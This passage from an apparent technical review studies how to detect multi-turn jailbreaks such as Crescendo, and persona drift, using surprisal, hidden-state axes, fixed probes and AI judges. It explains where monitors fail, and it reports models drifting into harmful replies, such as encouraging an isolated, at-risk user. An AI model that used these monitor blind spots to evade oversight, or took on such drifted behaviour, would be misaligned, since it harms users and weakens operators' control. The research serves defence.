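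Researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, with at most eight turns each, and trained simple classifiers to tell the successful attacks from the failed ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because the attacks differed in length. Failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because it could still be inferred from the length of the path.

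To remove this effect, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They then removed more turns from the end to find out how early the signal appears, using Llama Guard 4 for comparison:

| Turns available | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, path of the conversation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
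| AUROC, Llama Guard 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

So there is a weak signal after two turns, but the paper doesn't report the detection delay at a fixed threshold. The early-warning result also covers only successful attacks that lasted six turns or more. The published percentages imply that these were about 640 of roughly 5,240 successful attacks, or 12%.

The experiment included no innocent conversations, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense. The best classifier caught 68% of the successful attacks, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failed ones. The lack of innocent conversations also makes the comparison with Llama Guard 4 less meaningful, because a content filter is meant to recognize harmful text and there is no reason it should predict which attacks will succeed.

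### The same reply with more history

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) keeps a harmful reply fixed and changes how much of the conversation comes before it. It does this with Llama-3-8B and a version trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers reduced the success rate of various single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time.

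The researchers trained a small classifier on the models' hidden states to distinguish harmful from harmless replies to single prompts, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and fed the same final reply back to the models, first with only the last question, then with the last two turns, and so on. With more history, the classifier labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the turn just before the last question. Replacing the whole history with a direct request for the same content raised the number again.

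This would explain why defences trained on single prompts miss the attack. But it isn't a detector, and the study reports neither a detection delay nor a false-positive rate. Five conversations is also a very small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier might respond to something other than harmfulness. Any long conversation history could move the hidden states away from the single-prompt training examples, so the experiment needs harmless conversations as a control.

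### A direct test of surprisal

The same design would work for surprisal, with the reply's log-probability in place of its hidden states. A limited literature search found no study that compares the per-turn surprisal or perplexity of multi-turn jailbreaks with that of innocent conversations. The closest, *Chain-of-Lure* (2025), reports that the perplexity of an attack text rises over successive rounds of rewriting, but its baseline is attacks that succeeded in one round.

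Other researchers have made similar measurements for different purposes. *TRACER* (2026) uses surprisal at each step of a dialogue between an AI agent and a user to predict when the interaction will break down. *ERGO* (2025) monitors the average entropy of a model's replies to decide when to reset the conversation's context. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) scores each turn of a jointly written story with and without the preceding text, then takes the difference.

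For a reply $r_t$ with $n$ tokens, the corresponding calculation would be

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln p(r_t \mid \text{full history}) - \ln p(r_t \mid \text{reference context})\right],$$

where the reference context contains only the system prompt and the latest question. If a 200-token reply averages 1.1 nats per token with the full history and 1.5 nats without it, $\Delta_t$ is 0.4, and the history has made the reply 80 nats less surprising in total.

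Innocent conversations can also have a positive $\Delta_t$. If someone has spent ten messages describing their garden, the model's reply will be about that garden, and it would be very improbable given only the last question. The test must therefore check whether $\Delta_t$ is larger, or grows faster, in attacks than in comparable innocent conversations.

The difference in a reply's surprisal with and without the earlier turns could be small even in a successful attack. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) examines how much of the earlier history an attack still needs once the later messages exist. If the last message works almost as well alone, the reply will be about equally likely with or without that history.

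A useful test would need both human-written and automated attacks, including failed ones. It would also need innocent conversations that match the attacks in number of turns, message length and subject. Some of these should gradually become more specific about a sensitive topic, as a chemistry student's questions might. For every user message and every reply, the researchers would record surprisal with the full history, surprisal in the reference context, and entropy. For the replies, $\Delta_t$ is the more promising measure, because surprisal minus entropy averages zero in text that the model samples itself.

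The detector would then have to outperform turn count alone, message length alone and a content filter that also checks the replies. Given what happened to GradSafe, its threshold should be set on one source of innocent conversations and its false-positive rate measured on another. Detection delay should be measured from the first harmful reply. Alarms before that reply should be reported separately, because only they could prevent it. Even a rough measurement of a 0.1% false-positive rate per conversation would require about 10,000 innocent conversations.

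The statistics also have to allow for similarity between neighbouring turns. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined 202 conversations for links between turn-level measurements and manipulative replies by the assistant. Of 81 links that looked statistically significant when every turn counted as independent, 34 (42%) disappeared after correction. If neighbouring turns have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ turns contain only about as much information as

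$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. Schessl predicts a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 for per-turn perplexity but didn't measure it. At 0.3, 1,000 turns would count as about 540. The problem is much worse for running totals such as a CUSUM. Cumulative measures in the study had an average correlation of 0.93, which reduced 11,639 turns to the equivalent of 435. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by resampling whole conversations when they calculate confidence intervals, or by giving each conversation a single score.

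## How surprisal relates to a change of persona

Persona drift, such as a tutor gradually becoming a flatterer, gives a content filter even less to detect than multi-turn manipulation does. Surprisal would reveal drift if out-of-character replies were improbable, but they aren't when a model scores its own replies in the same conversation, because it sampled them from the same distribution it uses to score them. Comparing surprisal in two contexts avoids this problem but requires some assumptions about what a persona is.

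### Why a model's own replies look normal

The identity from the first section, that surprisal equals entropy on average, holds if the software samples every token at temperature 1, meaning from the model's unaltered probabilities, and a monitor scores the reply with those same probabilities. At position $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x_{<t}] = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\bigl(-\ln p(v \mid x_{<t})\bigr) = H_t.$$

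Excess surprisal therefore averages exactly zero at every position, whatever the persona. If the conversation has turned the tutor into a flatterer, flattering words are already likely, so they have no excess surprisal on average. Excess surprisal can detect a GCG suffix only because a search algorithm, rather than the model, chose those tokens.

A change of persona can change raw surprisal, because personas can differ in entropy. A persona that answers in stock phrases has lower entropy than one that improvises. But switching from small talk to program code also changes entropy, perhaps by much more.

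The identity fails if the software samples differently from how the monitor scores. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens even more, and truncated sampling discards the unlikely ones. Take a position with three possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| How the software picks the token | Expected surprisal (nats) | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
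| Temperature 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| Only the two likeliest tokens | 0.64 | −0.17 |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.36 | −0.45 |

The negative values don't indicate a change of persona, but their size varies. For temperatures slightly below 1, the average excess is about $-(1/T - 1)$ times the variance of surprisal at that position. A persona with a wider choice of words, or a change of subject, could therefore make the excess more negative. Scoring with the altered probabilities brings the average excess back to zero.

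### Similar text becomes more predictable

Surprisal may even fall as a new persona takes hold, because earlier replies in the same style make the next one easier to predict. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use this effect to measure how varied a set of texts is. They give a base model (one without chat training) several replies to the same prompt, one after another, and record

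$$a_k = -\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, p),$$

the surprisal of the $k$-th reply in bits, given the prompt $p$ and all the earlier replies. They divide this by the reply's length in bytes and average over random orderings, so that a fall in the curve can't come from one easy reply happening to be last. The final value equals the reply's surprisal on its own minus whatever the earlier replies make predictable.

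The surprisal curve drops sharply towards zero if the replies all say the same thing, declines gradually and levels off if they are varied but coherent, and stays high throughout if they are random noise. Surprisal can fall even when the replies don't share content. In one synthetic test, the words within each reply were scrambled but the replies followed a common template, and surprisal under Qwen2.5-3B still fell from one reply to the next.

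These replies were independent answers to one prompt, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real conversation, but its direction should be the same. After five flattering replies, a sixth is probably less surprising than the first was. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that undesired replies in general become more probable as examples of them accumulate in the context.

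Falling surprisal isn't a sign of drift either. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of that research, as examples accumulate, harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. A long conversation about tax returns will also settle into a subject and a tone. On a benchmark of texts generated at different temperatures, the final value of Khoriaty and colleagues' curve had a rank correlation of 0.93 with temperature, so an operator who lowered the temperature could mistake the result for a change in the model's character.

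### Scoring the reply in a second context

The reference-context test from the previous section scores each reply twice. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over replies in the full conversation and $Q$ its distribution in the reference context, which has only the system prompt and the latest question. If the software samples the reply from $P$, the average log-likelihood ratio for the whole reply is

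$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_r P(r) \ln \frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The expected surprisal of the reply in the reference context is the entropy of $P$ plus this divergence, so the second score includes the divergence, which self-scoring leaves out.

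Suppose a tutor would answer "No" to a student's question with a probability of 0.1 in the reference context and 0.4 after a long conversation, and "Yes" otherwise. The log ratio of the later probability to the reference probability is 1.39 nats if the reply is "No" and −0.41 if it is "Yes", with an average of 0.31 over replies generated after the conversation. A single reply can therefore give a negative value even though the tutor's behavior has changed. An operator with access to the full distributions can usually reduce this noise by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position in the reply and summing the results. Truncated sampling needs care because a token removed in the reference context has a probability of zero there, which makes the ratio infinite.

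The closest published measurement compares two models rather than one model in two contexts. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as the turn-by-turn divergence between a test model and GPT-4.1. Both get the same conversation, but GPT-4.1 also gets the user's original goal. In a rewriting task, the divergence settled at about 15 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 17.5 for one with 8 billion. These levels mostly reflect general differences between the models, so only changes over the conversation can indicate drift. A manipulation that moved both models equally wouldn't register. Comparing one model in two contexts avoids both problems.

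The drawback of using two contexts is that legitimate information, such as the garden description in the previous section, also raises the divergence. One could add a neutral summary of the topic to the reference context, but the result would then depend on what the summary left out.

A better remedy is to score text that doesn't depend on the topic. After each turn, the monitor makes a temporary copy of the conversation, appends a fixed question and scores two fixed answers to it. For the tutor, the question might be whether a weak essay deserves a high mark. One answer, $y_A$, is typical of the intended persona and the other, $y_B$, of a flatterer. The monitor then tracks

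$$g_t = \ln p(y_B \mid c_t, q) - \ln p(y_A \mid c_t, q),$$

where $c_t$ is the conversation after turn $t$ and $q$ is the question. It discards the copy afterwards, so the probe never affects the real conversation. Because the answers stay the same, differences in how predictable they are to begin with cancel out when one looks at the change in $g_t$. There is also no sampling noise, since the model doesn't write anything.

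The conversation's topic can still interfere if it makes one answer more natural than the other, for example after a long discussion of grading. Using several probes on unrelated subjects would help. The operator also has to choose the probes in advance, and a probe about essays may not detect that a tutor has become impatient.

### Persona as a hidden variable

How large a change to expect depends on how persona drift works. The most common theory treats the persona as a hidden variable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, argues for a version of this theory in which a language model learns a distribution over many characters during its initial training. Later training shifts this distribution towards a helpful assistant, and the conversation shifts it further.

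Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical form with two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any conversation. Both components assign probabilities to whole texts, so Bayes' rule gives their weights after a text $s$:

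$$\ln \frac{w_{-}(s)}{w_{+}(s)} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}.$$

The updated log odds are the starting log odds plus the evidence from the text. The ill-behaved component gains weight if it makes the text more probable than the well-behaved component does. Applying this derivation to a real model assumes that the model contains two such components.

Suppose the intended persona starts with odds of 99 to 1, which is 4.6 nats, and each turn provides 0.5 nats of evidence for another persona. After ten turns the evidence totals 5 nats and the odds have reversed:

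| Turns | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the other persona | 1% | 11% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99.5% |

Each turn provides the same evidence, yet almost all the visible change happens between turns 5 and 15. Behaviour that seems to change suddenly may therefore have a gradual cause.

Suppose all of one turn's 0.5 nats appeared as a change in the total surprisal of a 200-token reply, or 0.0025 nats per token. If the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the tokens are independent, the sampling error of the mean is $2.5/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.18$ nats, about seventy times the signal. The monitor would need a million tokens to reduce the error to the size of the signal. Even this estimate is optimistic, because self-scoring removes the signal from the excess entirely.

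The hidden-variable model also implies that topic would affect the reference-context test much more than a change of persona would. If the conversation changes only the weights of the two personas and not how each would answer the question, the divergence for the whole reply can't exceed the divergence between the old and new weights. Raising the other persona's weight from 1% to 60% therefore contributes at most 2.1 nats, and raising it to 100% contributes at most 4.6. In the previous section's example, the conversation history accounted for 80 nats.

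Real evidence can be much stronger than 0.5 nats per turn. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on statements typical of a disagreeable person and compared it with the original. For text from the disagreeable version, the log ratio averaged at least about 20 nats per sentence. They estimated that about three such sentences would change the original model's behaviour, and this roughly matched what they observed. But these sentences state the persona openly, and drift in an ordinary conversation is presumably far slower.

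Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked whether various statements were something it would say. They measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which makes this a fixed-probe measurement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for "Yes" couldn't be mistaken for a change of persona. It would be sensible to design probes the same way.

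The log odds of the persona-matching answer followed

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. (This $\alpha$ is a discount, not Wolf and colleagues' starting weight.) The researchers could also shift the log odds by adding a persona vector to the model's hidden states, and the two effects added up as the theory predicts. On steering strengths that they had left out when fitting the formula, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

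This is good support for S-shaped change on fixed probes, but evidence accumulates across turns more slowly than in the worked example. If the first turn contributes 0.5 nats and the discount is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, reversing odds of 99 to 1 takes 24 turns instead of 10. The examples were also explicit demonstrations of one trait. The formula describes averages over many questions, so an individual conversation will be noisier.

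### Why a paired ratio does better

Mean surprisal is noisy mainly because some words are hard to predict under any persona. An unusual surname might cost 9 nats whether a tutor or a flatterer mentions it. If the monitor scores each reply under a model of both personas and subtracts, the surname cancels, and only the words that depend on the persona are left:

$$L = \ln P_B(r \mid c) - \ln P_A(r \mid c).$$

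The mean of this difference gives a rough estimate of its variance. Suppose $L$ is normally distributed with mean $D$ nats over replies by persona $B$. The average of $e^{-L}$ over those replies must be 1, because it is the sum of all the probabilities under $P_A$. For a normal distribution, the variance must therefore be $2D$. Wolf and colleagues' measurements fit reasonably well, with a mean of about 20 nats per sentence and a variance of about 50, where the formula gives 40.

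With $D = 0.5$, the standard deviation of $L$ is 1 nat per reply. The total surprisal of a 200-token reply has a standard deviation of about 35 nats. If the software adds up ten independent replies and may flag 1% of normal conversations, the two methods compare as follows:

| Score over ten replies | Average if persona $A$ wrote them | Average if persona $B$ did | Standard deviation | Changed personas detected |
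|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, relative to its normal level | 0 | 5 | 112 | 1.1% |
| Paired ratio $L$ | −5 | 5 | 3.2 | 80% |

Surprisal is barely better than flagging conversations at random, even though the table is again based on the generous assumption that surprisal changes by the full 0.5 nats per reply. The paired ratio is useful after ten replies.

These figures assume that the monitor has accurate models of both personas. Nobody can extract these persona components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. For a deployed chatbot, the operator would also have to guess which personas the model might drift towards. Testing 100 candidate personas requires about $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats more evidence to keep the same protection against false alarms, or about nine more turns at 0.5 nats per turn.

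Using one model with two system prompts, one describing the tutor and one the flatterer, would take fewer resources. But both versions would also read the conversation so far, and if it is full of flattery, the version with the tutor prompt may start predicting flattery too. The ratio would then shrink just as the drift becomes serious. Scoring the reply with only the latest question avoids this, but many replies don't make sense without the earlier conversation. The paired ratio also shows no difference if the two personas would write the same reply, as they might when the student's essay is excellent.

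### Objections to the mixture picture

One problem is that any model's probabilities can be split into two components in endless ways, most of them unrelated to character. The mixture claim has content only if the components behave differently and keep doing so as the text grows. Wolf and colleagues' experiments are ambiguous on this point. In one, the divergence between the disagreeable copy and the original chat model stayed at 20 or more. In another, which appears to use the same two models but formats the text as a series of user messages, the divergence decayed as the original came to imitate the copy. The original serves as a fixed component in the first experiment and as the whole mixture in the second.

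Some changes in behaviour don't look like inference about a persona. Marks and colleagues doubt that a GCG suffix gives a model any reason to infer a more compliant assistant, and suspect that such strings exploit something like a bug. They also describe Claude Haiku 4.5 confirming in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answering that this is incorrect, and then correcting itself. They think their theory can accommodate such cases, but they leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. A monitor built around personas could miss behaviour that personas don't explain.

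If the model simply accumulated evidence, drift would also continue for as long as the evidence did. Dongre and colleagues instead found that divergence fluctuated around a stable level for about ten turns. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of its goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. The effect of reminders fits the mixture picture well enough, since a reminder is evidence for the original behaviour, but the stable level does not. The researchers attribute the stable level to a restoring force because high values tended to be followed by decreases. This is weak evidence, because independent random noise around a constant would show the same pattern.

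Comparing only two personas may also be too few. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. The conversations began similarly, but each model's final replies ended up in their own region of a space that represents meaning and style. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. These end states look more like habits of the individual model than a hidden opposite of the assistant, so a monitor that tests for one chosen alternative could easily miss them.

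The most technical objection is that in a mixture of fixed personas, text that the model samples itself can't change the weights on average, so any systematic drift has to come from the user or another outside source. Suppose the flatterer has a weight of 1% and praises the student half the time, while the tutor praises the student a tenth of the time. Praise raises the flatterer's weight to 4.8%, but only about 10% of replies contain praise. The other replies lower the weight to 0.56%, so the average is still 1%. Most replies therefore reinforce the intended persona slightly, which is also why Wolf and colleagues' theory requires more text from the attacker in a conversation than in a single prompt.

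Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a closely related requirement, the martingale property, on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had the models extend simple synthetic datasets and checked whether the predictions stayed the same on average. The predictions did so over short stretches but drifted over longer ones, so a model's own output can apparently shift its predictions without adding any new information. The order of the items in these datasets didn't matter, but order does matter in a conversation, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

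Researchers could use fixed probes to check persona in a similar way. They could run many conversations with neutral user messages and score the same probes after every turn. If the average probability of the flatterer's answer rises anyway, either the model is drifting on its own or the messages weren't as neutral as they seemed. Replacing the model's replies with ones from a fresh conversation would help distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the user's messages but removes most of the model's influence on itself.

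## Measured persona drift and what surprisal could add

Researchers have measured persona drift with text checks, hidden states, embeddings and AI judges, but rarely with token probabilities. Their experiments are still useful for judging surprisal, because what a surprisal monitor would have registered depends largely on how each experiment produced and sampled its replies.

### Drift from an assigned persona

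In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to be very happy and the other to reply only in French. Each of the 100 system prompts came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French persona, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated how much of the answer was in French. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with the probe question and had the tested copy answer again, which left the original conversation unchanged.

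Over 200 random pairs of prompts, the average score fell as the conversation went on. The model also began to follow the other copy's prompt, although it received only that copy's messages and not the prompt itself. Li and colleagues suspect that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it. In one attention head of the smaller Llama-2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped between turns.

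The surprisal of the model's own replies would probably have shown little of this drift. The software sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. A monitor that used the probabilities from before this cutoff would therefore have found surprisal below entropy on average, whether or not the model was in character.

Scoring the reply again in a reference context should detect a change of language much better. Suppose an English opening word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the French prompt in a fresh conversation, and 1 in 2 after eight rounds. That word alone adds 6.2 nats to the difference between the two scores. Later words add much less, because once a reply has started in English, more English is likely in both contexts. Averaging over a 200-token reply reduces the 6.2 nats to 0.03 per token, so a monitor should use the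 total or the largest single-token difference.

This benchmark would also be a good test for the paired ratio, since the researchers know both personas that the model might follow, which an operator rarely does. For a rule as explicit as "reply in French", a language detector is simpler than a surprisal measure.

### Drift from the default assistant

Many chatbots have no assigned persona beyond the character that their developers trained. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt. A judge model discarded answers that didn't express the role. For each remaining role, the researchers averaged the hidden states at a middle layer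 over all the answer tokens. The axis is the default assistant's average minus the mean of the role averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r.$$

Projecting a reply's average hidden state onto $v$ shows how close the model is to its usual character.

Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three tested models barely moved along the axis when helping with coding or writing, but all three moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

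Much of this drift may be a response to the latest message rather than a gradual slide. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position from the meaning of the user's message alone, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Earlier turns could still matter, since they also shape the user's messages.

The reference-context test keeps the latest message, so if an emotional disclosure in that message moves the model by itself, it does so in both contexts, and the difference between the two scores misses the change. A fixed probe can also miss it, because the probe adds a neutral question after that message, which may bring the usual character back. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen began as a broker of insider information and returned to the assistant range after a series of ordinary requests for explanations.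 It had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the reruns.

### Whether drift comes before harm

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has moved away from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful replies. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining each role with ten unrelated questions, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful replies. The particular role also matters, since "demon" gave more harmful replies than "angel" even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

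In this experiment the persona shift came before the harm, and a content filter would often have found nothing to flag in the first reply. It would easily have flagged the second turn, however, because the harmful request was stated openly.

Content filters are more likely to miss a reply that is out of character but breaks no policy. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen discussed AI consciousness with a user whose family was worried about them, and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. Neither reply gives dangerous instructions, so a filter for weapons, crime or explicit self-harm would probably not flag it. An operator could add a policy against encouraging isolation, but deciding whether a reply breaks it takes much of the same judgement as detecting the drift.

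In the most serious case, Llama slowly moved away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged a simulated user who spoke of leaving the world behind. A drift monitor would need to catch this pattern. The case studies don't include a content filter, so it is plausible but untested that one would have flagged nothing until the harmful reply. They are also selected examples, so they don't show how many conversations move just as far without harm.

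Lu and colleagues kept the hidden states from falling below a minimum position on the axis, which reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of general ability. The same minimum wouldn't work as an alarm threshold because it lies roughly at the average position of ordinary assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would set off the alarm.

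### Long coding sessions

The coding conversations in that study were short. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real sessions in which an AI agent edits files and runs tools for hours. Their main session had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 positions, they copied the context, asked the model probe questions in the copy, and then discarded the copy. The five probes in the main analysis were about how the model sees itself as a programmer, including its favourite programming language.

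A judge model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). Ding and colleagues also asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure, to separate the effect of a session's content from that of its length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

For the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. A 23rd model, Kimi K2.6, was tested at only one position and had a gap of +1.00. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The change could be harmless, as when a model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. A content filter should ignore such an answer, and many operators would too.

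Across a larger collection of 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly. A surprisal change-point detector calibrated on the start of the session could therefore include the changed character in its baseline. It would need a baseline from fresh conversations instead.

It is also unclear how much of this is drift in the usual sense. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect, so coding-session text in general seems to cause it, rather than a particular history. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a transcript written by Claude. This would seriously confound a surprisal monitor, because another model may assign Claude's wording a low probability whatever its own persona is.

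The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Judges agreed with a kappa of only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of +0.165 over the 57 sessions, but five judges from different model families disagreed even on whether the gap was positive or negative. They agreed more on which models drifted most. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 while GPT-6 was close to zero, so current models seem to differ widely.

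Surprisal could be most useful here. Ding and colleagues' procedure would need only a small change to become a fixed-probe test. After each stretch of the session, one would measure the log odds of "Python" against "I don't have preferences" instead of judging a free answer. The result would not depend on a judge or on random sampling. The nonsense filler would be a poor control, because thousands of tokens of it could themselves change the model's probabilities. Ordinary conversation of the same length would be better.

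Direct questions about a model's persona may also miss some of the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered such questions consistently while their spontaneous behaviour moved away from the persona. Asking the tutor to grade a weak essay should therefore be more informative than asking whether it is strict.

### Telling persona from topic

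Even if a monitor measures character accurately, its readings may depend mostly on the topic of the conversation. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B onto personality traits in 2,940 simulated conversations. When the users had no assigned personality, topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variance in these traits between conversations. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic.

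Suppose topic explains 60% of the variance of a normally distributed score, so that the standard deviation within one topic is 0.63 of the overall one. Suppose also that a change of persona shifts the score by one overall standard deviation, and that the monitor is allowed to flag 1% of normal conversations. A single threshold then catches 9% of the conversations in which the persona changed, while a separate threshold for each topic catches 23%. With the single threshold, the false alarms would also be concentrated in a few topics.

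Topic would probably confound surprisal even more, because surprisal changes with anything that affects how predictable the text is. In Lu and colleagues' data, the directions that separate personas explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

To remove the effect of topic in debates between models, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding of all replies on a topic from each reply's embedding. A monitor could similarly subtract a topic's average surprisal, but this might remove real drift too. If therapy-like conversations reliably change the model's character, the average for that topic already includes the change.

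The user's style has a similar effect. In the mirroring experiments, Gemma became more ironic with ironic users and more diplomatic with diplomatic ones, without being told to. The differences between opposite styles were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. If these figures describe individual conversations with normally distributed scores, even the smallest corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. Hidden states can therefore separate two extreme styles, but detecting a small departure from normal is much harder. Mirroring is not necessarily a fault, since many people like a chatbot that adapts its tone. An ironic reply is more predictable after several ironic messages, so its surprisal would not reveal the change.

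### The closest existing comparison

A limited search of papers from mid-2025 onwards found no test of surprisal against labelled persona drift. In the closest work, Dongre and colleagues measured how far a model's predictions diverge from GPT-4.1's. They also had a judge rate each reply from 1 to 5 and measured how similar the reply was to GPT-4.1's. The models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a profile and a goal, so the ratings cover consistency with the profile as well as progress towards the goal.

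The next table shows what happened when the researchers reminded the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7, averaged over all turns.

| Model | Divergence, without → with reminders | Similarity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 0.573 → 0.556 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 0.538 → 0.532 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 0.506 → 0.516 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

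Divergence fell and the rating rose on all three models, which is mildly encouraging for measures based on probabilities. Similarity moved in the wrong direction on two of them. But agreement between averages doesn't show that divergence can identify individual out-of-character replies. A second summary in the paper gives very different values for what appears to be the same comparison, with divergences between 0.21 and 0.53 and ratings above 4. Both summaries show an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

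It is also unclear how the divergence would work in practice, because the definition requires both models' full distributions over the same vocabulary, and Llama and GPT-4.1 have different vocabularies. Comparing one model in two contexts would avoid this mismatch.

### Access, cost and error rates

The choice of monitor depends first on what the operator can see. Judges and embeddings need only the text, so outsiders can use them with closed models. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating dialogues, asks the persona the same probe questions before and during a conversation and measures drift as the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and new answers. This takes little compute, but a model that samples its answers will word them differently each time, so some distance is normal. The operator would have to measure that normal distance on repeated answers from fresh conversations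 before setting a threshold.

Judges need far more computation if they check often. Leins and colleagues had four models rate simulated students with ADHD after every four messages, using an 18-item questionnaire. A conversation with 14 student replies required 28 completed questionnaires, or two per reply. Reading a position on the Assistant Axis requires one projection per token. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, each projection takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 140 billion for producing the token.

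| Monitor | Access needed | Extra computation | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess surprisal of the reply | Token probabilities | Almost none | Averages zero on text the model sampled itself; no test on labelled drift |
| Reply scored in a reference context | Token probabilities for any given text | A second pass over the reply | No test on labelled drift |
| Log odds of fixed probe answers | The same, plus a copy of the conversation | A short pass for each probe | Predictable response to explicit persona examples; false-positive rate unknown |
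| Assistant Axis | Hidden states | One projection per token | Correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with later harmful replies; no false-positive rate |
| Embedding distance | Text | Writing and embedding probe answers | Similarity moved the wrong way on two of three models for Dongre and colleagues |
| AI judge | Text | Up to several model calls per reply | Kappa of 0.42 between judges for Ding and colleagues |

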